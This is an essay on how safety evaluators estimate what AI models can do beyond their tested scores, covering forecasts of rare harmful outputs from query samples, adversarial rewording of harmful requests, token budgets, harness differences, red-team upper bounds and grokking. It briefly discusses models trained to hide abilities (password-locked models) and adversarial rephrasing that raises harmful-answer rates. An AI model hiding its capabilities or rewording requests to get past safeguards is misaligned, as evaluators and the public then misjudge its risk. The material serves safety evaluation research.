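| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²·⁶⁷ and so on. With the sign as printed, the last forecast would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%. An error that large would have ruined the paper's results, so the printed sign is presumably only a misprint.

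### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save money, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence after each query, which requires no sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as a simulated deployment, and compared the forecast with the highest probability in that deployment.

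The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which matters more for safety because an underestimate gives false reassurance. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth.

However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the typical error by a factor of almost five.

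Another experiment is closer to Tern's situation because it concerns something absent from the test. Jones and colleagues set a threshold that hardly any test queries, and often none, had crossed, then forecast how common queries that cross it would be in deployment. The forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with at least 2,000 for the bell curve. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced the error to a factor of about 2.5, so much of the original error came from chance in which queries a test included. A developer normally has only one test set and can't reduce the error this way.

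They also tried the method with repeated sampling, which a capability test would require. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of the harmful information. When no test query produced that information more than half the time but some deployment query did, the method forecast this in 75% of cases. That is impressive for a method that uses only the weaker queries. But it needs around ten queries that each succeed at least once. Tern has none, and a task with no successes has no finite score to use in fitting the line.

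All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues say that they didn't study changes in the source, and that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to trick anyone. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. Someone who keeps rephrasing a request until it works isn't drawing queries at random, and could find a rare query that works much sooner than the forecasts predict.

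Angell and colleagues make a forecast of their own for unseen queries. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of queries whose probability of harm is at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is

1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ

If one query in 1,000 exceeds *τ*, a deployment of 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one. The formula requires the queries to be independent and to come from one distribution. Unlike the fitted line, it can't extrapolate beyond the test, because *F* is measured directly from the test queries. If none of those exceeded *τ*, the measured *F*(*τ*) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. The forecasts fit well when the 7,725 rewordings were split at random into a test set and a deployment set. But a random split can put rewordings of the same request in both sets, so the result is weaker evidence about requests on new subjects.

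### Strategies that appear only once

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't need probabilities for individual queries. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers needed to estimate the probabilities of rare items. Suppose Tern's testers watch 50 of its break-in attempts and sort them by strategy, such as guessing passwords or exploiting an outdated server. Four strategies appear exactly once, and all the others appear at least twice. The estimated chance that the next attempt uses a strategy they haven't seen is

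strategies seen once / attempts = 4/50 = 8%

This probability of meeting something new is the "unseen mass". It may seem odd that strategies the testers have seen can measure the ones they haven't, but the reason is simple. Say that a strategy has probability *p* on each attempt. The chance that it stays hidden for *n* attempts and then appears on the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* + 1 attempts is (*n* + 1) × *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, since its one appearance could come at any of *n* + 1 places. The two differ only by the factor *n* + 1. Adding up over all strategies gives the identity that *Forking* (2026) sets out:

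expected number seen once in *n* + 1 attempts / (*n* + 1) = expected unseen mass after *n* attempts

Strictly, then, 50 attempts estimate the unseen mass after 49. The difference is at most 1/*n* on average, or two percentage points here.

The random error is a bigger problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee proved by McAllester and Ortiz in 2003. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within

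1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *n*)

of the true unseen mass. For 50 attempts this comes to 74 percentage points, so the guarantee allows anything from zero to 82%. Getting it down to five points would take about 10,000 attempts. The guarantee covers every possible distribution and is therefore pessimistic. A rougher calculation, which treats the four single appearances as an ordinary random count, gives a range of about 2% to 20%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested the estimate on two artificial distributions and found that it followed the true unseen mass closely.

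The same paper estimates how quickly further attempts will reduce the unseen mass. The change per attempt is about −2*N*₂/*n*², where *N*₂ is the number of strategies seen exactly twice. If Tern's testers saw three such strategies, each extra attempt would at first lower the chance of seeing a new one by about 0.24 percentage points. This could help them decide whether another day of testing is worth the money.

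The estimate depends on what the testers count as one strategy. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to text written by language models and points out that counting paraphrases as separate types inflates the number seen once. If two of Tern's four rare strategies are actually the same strategy, only two were seen once, and the estimate falls from 8% to 4%.

The 8% is also not the chance of a capability jump, because the next new strategy may be useless, and one that appears once in a thousand attempts may be the one that works. *Articulation Upper Bounds* therefore separately estimates how much value a fresh sample could still add. Doing the same for break-in tasks would require some measure of partial progress.

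The estimate cannot measure how many workable prompts or harnesses remain untried, because testers choose their methods deliberately. A team that tries 50 different harnesses once each would estimate a 100% chance that the next will be of a new kind, simply because it avoided repeating itself, while a team that keeps using its favourite would get a figure near zero.

### When the model changes

Both methods extrapolate from a sample of draws to a larger number of draws from the same source. In their formulas, *n* is the number of queries or attempts, and there is no variable for time.

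The fitted line's constants, *a* and *b*, describe one model receiving one stream of queries. Suppose that in June somebody fine-tunes Tern in a way that halves the exponent of every elicitation probability, turning one in 10,000 into one in 100. In the example above, the original model would need about 51 times as many queries to reach such a probability. The March test could predict the effect of those extra queries, but not whether anybody will do the fine-tuning. Such changes can also take little effort. Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more likely as a step in their measurement by adjusting activations, without any training.

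In the Good–Turing formula, the probabilities *p* change with the model. If Tern's harness has no debugger, any strategy that needs one has a probability of zero and adds nothing to the unseen mass, however long testing runs. If Tern is given a debugger, that strategy could become the one it uses most. Smaller mismatches may matter too. *Forking* applied the estimate to a model's training text. It counted the continuations that appeared exactly once after a given context and used this count to predict how often new continuations would appear in separate validation text. The prediction followed the overall pattern but was too low, perhaps partly because the two sets of text were cut up differently.

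For Tern, these methods could estimate at most the part of the elicitation gap *g* that someone could close by trying more often with the same setup. That part can be large, as the 10,000-sample experiment shows. The estimate would leave out gains from new harnesses and all of *m*, the term for methods that nobody had invented at the time of the test.

Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecast continuously on a deployed model's real queries. This would detect a change in the model or its users because the highest scores would start to rise faster than previously forecast. It would detect the change only after it had happened, but the developer might still have time to act before the first clear success.

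### Could past training gains predict future ones?

These methods describe queries to one model, but one could try applying them to improvements in training. Each improvement would be a draw, its size would be the score, and one could use the largest gains so far to predict the largest of the next hundred. This requires a public list of improvements and their sizes.

Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, keeps one of the best. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy, using eight H100 chips, in as little time as possible. The first 21 records, from May 2024 to January 2025, cut the time from 45 minutes to 2.93. That makes 20 gains:

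| Training time cut by | Number of records |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 5 |
| 5% to 10% | 6 |
| 10% to 20% | 4 |
| 20% to 30% | 2 |
| More than 30% | 3 |

The median cut is 8%, and the largest is 32%. Four records account for half the total speed-up (measured in logarithms, so that successive gains add). The speedrun's track for a somewhat larger model looks similar. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post analysing both tracks, finds that the vast majority of records on the larger model's track beat the previous one by a modest factor.

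Predicting the next large gain requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues' straight line amounts to an exponential tail, in which gains become rarer by the same factor with each fixed increase in size. A power law has a much heavier tail, because it takes a doubling in size to make gains rarer by the same factor each time. The table below shows both fitted to the ten largest logarithmic gains in the speedrun.

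| Assumed tail | Speed-up that 1 gain in 100 exceeds | Speed-up that 1 gain in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Power law | 9 times | 7 million times |

The largest gain on record is a factor of 1.47. A speed-up of seven million is not credible, but ten data points can't rule out either the power law or a ceiling on gains. The top three gains are nearly equal, at 30%, 30% and 32%, as they might be if single improvements rarely exceeded that size. Jones and colleagues also had to choose a tail shape, but they could check their choice against up to 90,000 further queries, whereas no comparable set of further training improvements exists to check this one.

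The speedrun also lists only successes, while extreme-value methods need the total number of draws, including failures. If the speedrun's 20 gains came from 200 attempts, the largest was a one-in-200 event, but if they came from 20,000 attempts, it was a one-in-20,000 event. Many runs can lie behind a success. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI coding agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks on a variant of the contest that counts training steps. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990.

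One row isn't necessarily one improvement, either. The record with the largest gain combined several changes to the model's design, and a later one combined five. When Jordan changed the timing rules after the twenty-first record, that record's time rose by 2.2%, slightly more than the amount by which it had beaten the twentieth.

The gains aren't exchangeable, because contributors tend to use up the easy ideas first. The median cut in time was 12% over the first ten gains and 6% over the next ten. Extrapolating this decline would have missed the large gain in November 2024, when the twelfth record, which switched to a new way of computing the model's attention, cut the time by 30%. The tenth and eleventh records had cut it by 5% and 8%.

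Small gains can also arrive close together. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months through many separate improvements. A developer who tests twice a year would see this as one jump. To predict it, they would need to know how gains cluster in time as well as how large each one is.

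Even a much longer list would omit ideas that help only in large models, because the contest fixes the data and hardware and keeps the model small. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cites its author's earlier research, which found that gains from new algorithms grow as models use more computation, and says that none of the speedrun's improvements clearly shows strong growth of this kind. It also mentions tricks that work only at one model size. A tail fitted to the speedrun would therefore include some gains that disappear in large models and omit the ones that would matter most there.

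## Experiments on how much capability testing leaves unfound

The elicitation gap *g* concerns methods that already exist, unlike the speedrun's records, which come from new training methods. Researchers can measure part of this gap directly by testing the same model with different amounts of effort. The token budget is the easiest thing to change.

### Larger token budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, a company with its own private cyber evaluations. AISI used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a planted weakness to obtain a secret string, and allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added "compaction", which replaces older parts of the record of the attempt with a summary. Recent models made productive use of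 token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow.

The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A later AISI paper used 71 tasks. If this set was the same size, 8% is about six tasks, so the percentage is imprecise. It is clearer that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. Tern's testers stopped at two million tokens. At these prices, they could have given Tern one attempt at the 50-million limit on each of its 100 tasks for about $1,000.

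AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon. AISI fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time a skilled person would need for each task. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

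At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a sevenfold increase would normally take about 13 months. If Tern's testers used the small budget in March and the large one in September, an unchanged model could appear to have made a year's progress.

The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. AISI's researchers had already warned that without the 2.5-million cap, the newest models would succeed too often for reliable horizon estimates, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

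The token budget also affects the estimated speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months, though this conversion is rough because AISI fitted the 4.7 months to a longer period. Over the six months until Tern's next test, the slower trend multiplies task length by 2.4 and the faster one by about 4. Testers who use a small budget may therefore underestimate both the current model's abilities and how much the next one will improve.

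A small token budget lowers results most on long tasks. AISI looked at 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. This minimum grew roughly in proportion to the time a person needs for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. With a power of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent twice as many tokens. AISI also gives a looser illustration, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task, but those numbers grow faster than the fitted power implies.

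The same relationship suggests that token budget is not the only limit. If it were, a budget 20 times larger would have let models handle tasks at least 20 times longer, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. Some of the remaining failures are probably on tasks the models can't do with this harness at any budget, although the shortage of long tasks makes this hard to judge.

### Reading the end of the curve

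To draw such a curve, testers run each attempt up to the maximum budget and note how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at a budget of *t* tokens is then

*S*(*t*) = attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens / all attempts

An attempt that reaches the token limit without success might have succeeded with another million tokens, or might never have succeeded. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they call such observations censored. A success at 10 million tokens still counts at 50 million, so *S*(*t*) can't fall as *t* grows, and the score at the cut-off is a lower bound on the score at any larger budget. If the curve is still rising at the cut-off, the score at a larger budget is probably higher.

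*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI paper behind these results, measures how fast the curve is rising by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth = (*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, its score is growing by 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. The paper treats anything below 1 point as weak growth. All ten models exceeded that on the cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, as did all six tested on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, at 10 million. One could extend the line to predict results at larger budgets, but AISI is still developing methods for such forecasts.

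A flat curve is harder to interpret. AISI reports that no model finished The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 20 million would have seen a flat line at zero for every model, including those that took over the network with larger budgets. Tern's curve is also flat at zero, but its testers stopped at two million tokens. They could learn more by counting the steps Tern completes, because a model that gets further with each increase in budget hasn't reached a plateau.

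A curve also goes flat when the attempts stop early. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added only 0.3 points. But the models hardly used the larger budget, because AISI ended an attempt once a model had given three similar answers in a row, which happened in at least 99.5% of attempts. The plateau is good evidence that these models had run out of new answers in this setup, but only weak evidence of what they could do with a harness that put the tokens to better use.

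Training can also cause a plateau. Developers often train a model to reason under a fixed token limit. *Budget Internalization* (2026) finds that this improves results on hard mathematics at that limit but reduces how much the model gains from a higher one. A plateau may therefore come from the limit the developer chose, and the same model trained with a higher limit might keep improving.

### Which kind of effort helps

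The AISI paper compares three ways of using a larger budget to test the same models: letting one attempt run longer, letting the model submit several answers within an attempt, and dividing the same total budget among ten separate attempts. The table gives the average gain in percentage points for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Budget above the usual maximum | Repeated submissions | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
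|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains overlap, so they can't be added. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, so solving one more raises the score by about 8 percentage points. HealthBench gives partial credit, but the repeated-submissions column counts an answer as a success if its score passes a threshold near the median, so that column uses a different scale from the first.

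HealthBench scores therefore level off with more tokens but not with more attempts. A developer who saw only the first column would think more effort was pointless. However, the last two columns count the model's best answer, and a patient who receives ten answers has to know which one is best. When AISI scored the first or last answer instead, HealthBench results fell more than those on any other benchmark, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

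This matters less for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. The value of such feedback depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success.

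The small gains on software tasks are compatible with AISI's statement that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro already use up to about 16 million tokens, and the table counts only gains beyond that budget. How much a standard test misses therefore depends on which token budget counts as standard.

Other groups have also found limits to what a larger budget can do. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the model's estimated time horizon barely changed. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a wide mix of tasks. Longer attempts eventually stopped helping, and extra attempts helped less than they might have because the models often failed to choose the right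 answer from those they had produced. That study left out methods that compress the record of earlier work. AISI's tests used one, which may explain some of the difference.

Even within computer security, a larger budget can help on some tasks and not others. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), extra spending raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but did not meaningfully raise them on a benchmark of defensive work, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at a lower cost than some other models. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. This fits most of these results but not METR's, since software agents can usually check their work by running their code.

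Testers can also fine-tune the model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that a little fine-tuning usually recovers abilities that a model has been trained to hide, but may fail when testers have no good examples to train on. AISI's comparison didn't include fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the six models had abilities that all three kinds of extra effort missed.

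### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model keep its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts the record when it gets long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

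| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Raising the effort from low to maximum improved the Standard score by 45 points, but the result was still far below Astra's score in the Provider Adapter harness with no extra reasoning. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best Standard run. Testers who varied only the reasoning effort would have seen the score rise by just 3.4 points at the last step, and might have concluded that Astra was close to its limit.

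OpenAI had described the cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens.

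OpenAI benefits commercially from higher scores, but ARC Prize then published its own results with both kinds of harness. ARC Prize also had a good reason to use the simpler Standard harness, since giving every company's model the same minimal interface makes comparisons fair. But that harness can mislead a developer who is checking a danger threshold. If the threshold had been 90%, Astra would have scored safely below it on the Standard harness, which lacks features that OpenAI already used in its own products. In the terms used for Tern, the gain belongs to *g*, and the fraction *c* that users would close is near 1, because those products have the features turned on.

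### Project Naptime

The best-known earlier example is Project Naptime, a harness for finding software flaws. No language model did very well on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark that Meta published in 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unreasonably hard. The model had to answer immediately from a program's source code, with no written reasoning. Naptime let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger. It also ran several independent attempts and checked each one automatically.

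One group of tasks asked the model to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory. These are the average scores, out of 1:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
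| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Barnett and Thiergart cite this as an increase from 5% to 71% of the vulnerabilities for GPT-4 Turbo, and to 100% with several attempts. Meta published a score of 0.05, although Glazunov and Brand got 0.02 when they repeated the test. But these scores include partial credit, and none of the successes with the original prompt in the repeated test were complete. Counting only full exploits, the change was larger, because GPT-4 Turbo went from none to nearly all of them.

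The harness barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability to handle so many tools. Their original prompt didn't mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. When they added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 attempts.

Their other headline result is weaker. On tasks that required the model to crash a program, they report a top score of 0.76, up from 0.24. They then noticed that some of the programs had an unintended easy crash. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime over 20 attempts fell to 0.55, compared with 0.32 for the original prompt with the same number of attempts and the same crash detector. With one attempt each, Naptime scored 0.32 and the original prompt scored 0.26. Naptime still helped, but much of the apparent gain on these tasks came from repeated attempts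 and a faulty test.

### How much harnesses usually matter

Astra and Naptime are famous because the differences were so large, but broader comparisons give mixed results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for software engineering and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two harnesses. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a planned comparison of three harnesses and five models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in which changing the harness moved the same model's score by up to 28 points.

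Differences are much smaller in some other tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%. If about half the runs succeeded, a typical harness's success rate was less than 3 percentage points from the average, and a typical model's was about 8 points from it. These are average effects, so they would not show whether two harnesses solved the same number of tasks but different ones. Kimi K3 needed twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness (2.6 million) as in another (1.3 million).

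METR compared its own general harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat its simple loop in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat its more elaborate harness in 14.5% of them for GPT-5. Neither difference is significant. The commercial tools are designed for a person to check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, though no user was present. METR thinks small changes to these tools could bring moderate gains.

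These studies suggest that testers miss the most capability when a harness lacks something the model depends on, such as its earlier reasoning or a suitable tool. Swapping one competent harness for another usually matters less. Tern's testers should therefore first check whether their plain harness discards or withholds something the model needs. But the studies compared only existing harnesses, so the small differences between them don't rule out a much better new one.

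Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that future models might need less help from scaffolding, though they called this very uncertain. Later evidence is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives reported scores on a software benchmark that range from 23.2% to 38.8% across harnesses for GPT-4o, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Combining two versions of Opus makes the comparison less exact. AISI found that newer models also gain less from several short attempts, but they gain more from long ones. The Astra result also shows that a harness can still hide a very large ability in one of the strongest models.

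### Can testing set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that Naptime shows why evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on capability. A tester who had read Meta's results would have thought GPT-4 Turbo nearly useless at this work. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from documents or examples it reads during an attempt. Testers who score each part separately have no good way to predict this.

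In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer argues that testing can put an upper limit on risk under certain conditions. The limit covers only the harm that particular people could do with a model in a particular deployment, not everything the model could do. The developer has a "red team" stand in for those people and try to get dangerous results from the model. If the red team is more capable than they are, its best result should be at least as dangerous as theirs. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably have more skill.

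Suppose Tern's red team is stronger than any criminal group with access to Tern. It tries many harnesses, gives each attempt 50 million tokens, and solves 6 of 100 new held-out tasks. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 11.5%. If Clymer's assumption holds, the criminals couldn't do better than the red team on such tasks in March, and the developer can say they are below its 20% threshold.

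The argument requires a fixed deployment, meaning that neither the model nor the methods around it change. Clymer accepts that no red team can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community, which may invent much better methods after the test. He proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and testing again as methods improve. When researchers publish a better harness, the red team can use it too, so it stays ahead of the lone wolves. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still restrict it. Barnett and Thiergart similarly say that testers' advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, disappear if somebody steals the model or publishes its weights.

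Barnett and Thiergart's argument applies to all of *g* and also to *m*, the gain from methods not yet invented. No test can put a limit on either. Clymer's argument applies to *c* × *g*, the part of the gap that a specified group would close. While the deployment is fixed, *m* is zero by assumption. Each retest brings newly published methods into *g*, but the March result doesn't limit what those methods will add before the retest. How long that exposure lasts depends on the testing schedule.

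Both arguments can therefore be correct, and Clymer's is more useful for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The hard part is showing that the red team is stronger, though Clymer considers this fairly straightforward because it comes down to comparing labour and skill. The experiments suggest that whether the team is stronger also depends on details. One added sentence nearly tripled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score, and an amateur might have thought of that sentence before an expert did. Still, ARC Prize and Meta published standard tests under fixed conditions and were not acting as red teams, so their low scores don't refute an argument about people who spend months trying to get the highest score they can.

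The argument is also much stronger for lone attackers than for governments. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the best a state could do is classified, so a developer can't easily tell whether its red team is better. Without that comparison, the red team's score is only another lower bound. It is also only a lower bound if the concern is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

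### Elicitation coverage in practice

Elicitation coverage is the share of workable elicitation methods that a test has tried or used a substitute for. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody has a list of all the workable methods. The Good–Turing estimate can't provide it either when testers choose their methods deliberately rather than at random. Evaluators check a few kinds of elicitation effort and use judgement for the rest.

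*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets a target similar to Clymer's. Testers should try to match the improvement that a motivated bad actor could achieve through fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation. The paper notes that further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear stopping point. Testers could put in more effort than any attacker would, adjusted for the quality of the work, but DeepMind thinks this is probably too cautious and a poor use of effort. The paper leaves open how much effort is enough.

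AISI tests token budgets more systematically than harnesses. It now runs models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. Its comparison across benchmarks, however, used a single simple harness, and its paper describes the results as a conservative lower bound. The Astra scores show that a thorough search over budgets in one harness can still miss most of the gap.

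AISI and Irregular also calculate the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. It is very high at small budgets, when almost nothing succeeds, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that were going to fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop when estimating what an attack would cost a criminal who wants to spend as little as possible on each success. But a test that stops there would miss tasks that a state could solve by spending much more per success.

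Outside evaluators may not know what the developer has already tried. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used its own test results and the model's reasoning traces, and relied on OpenAI's statements about elicitation, training and expected capabilities. METR concluded that if existing trends continued for six months, further development would pose low risk for the threats it considered. It could not rule out a sharp break from those trends, such as one caused by a new algorithm or a much larger training run.

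## Experiments on late and cheap changes to training

Unlike a larger token budget or a better harness, further training changes the model itself, and in small neural networks the effect can be very abrupt.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their main example was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do after 12. The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 equations, and the researchers held out the rest. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves did not show that 5 comes after 4.

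| Training steps | Accuracy on training equations | Accuracy on held-out equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Close to 100% | Near chance (about 1%) |
| 100,000 | Close to 100% | Only beginning to rise |
| Nearly 1,000,000 | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement "grokking". Most of their other runs ended at 100,000 steps. If this run had ended slightly before that, testers would have measured a score of about 1% on 4,656 held-out equations, accurate to within 0.3 percentage points. They would have concluded that the network had memorised its training equations and learned nothing general. The loss on held-out equations, which penalises confident wrong answers, got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000. If testers had extrapolated that trend, they would have wrongly predicted that more training could only do harm.

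A flat score can also mean that no improvement will follow. On a more complicated formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps, even when they trained on 95% of the table. Testers who saw only the held-out scores at an early step couldn't have told this case from the division case.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data, and it mostly disappeared when data was plentiful. On another task, which involved combining rearrangements of five objects, the networks trained on 25–30% of the table. Within that range, each percentage point removed lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long.

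Grokking is a clear example of a late gain, but it took a lot of extra computation. A million steps amounted to roughly 110,000 passes through the training equations, about a thousand times as many as the network needed to memorise them. Language models usually see most of their training data about once, and no developer would train one a thousand times longer in the hope of a late gain.

### Gradual change inside the network

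Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network memorised these quickly and learned to do the others after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They found that the abrupt improvement in test results followed a long period of gradual change inside the network.

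They then worked out how the finished network did the addition. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. If you turn it by *a* marks and then by *b*, the pointer ends at *a* + *b*, wrapped around if necessary. The network represents each number as an angle, through its sine and cosine, and combines the angles with the identities taught in school trigonometry. It then scores every possible answer *c* using

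cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/113

This score is highest when *c* is the right answer. With a single value of *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high for all five.

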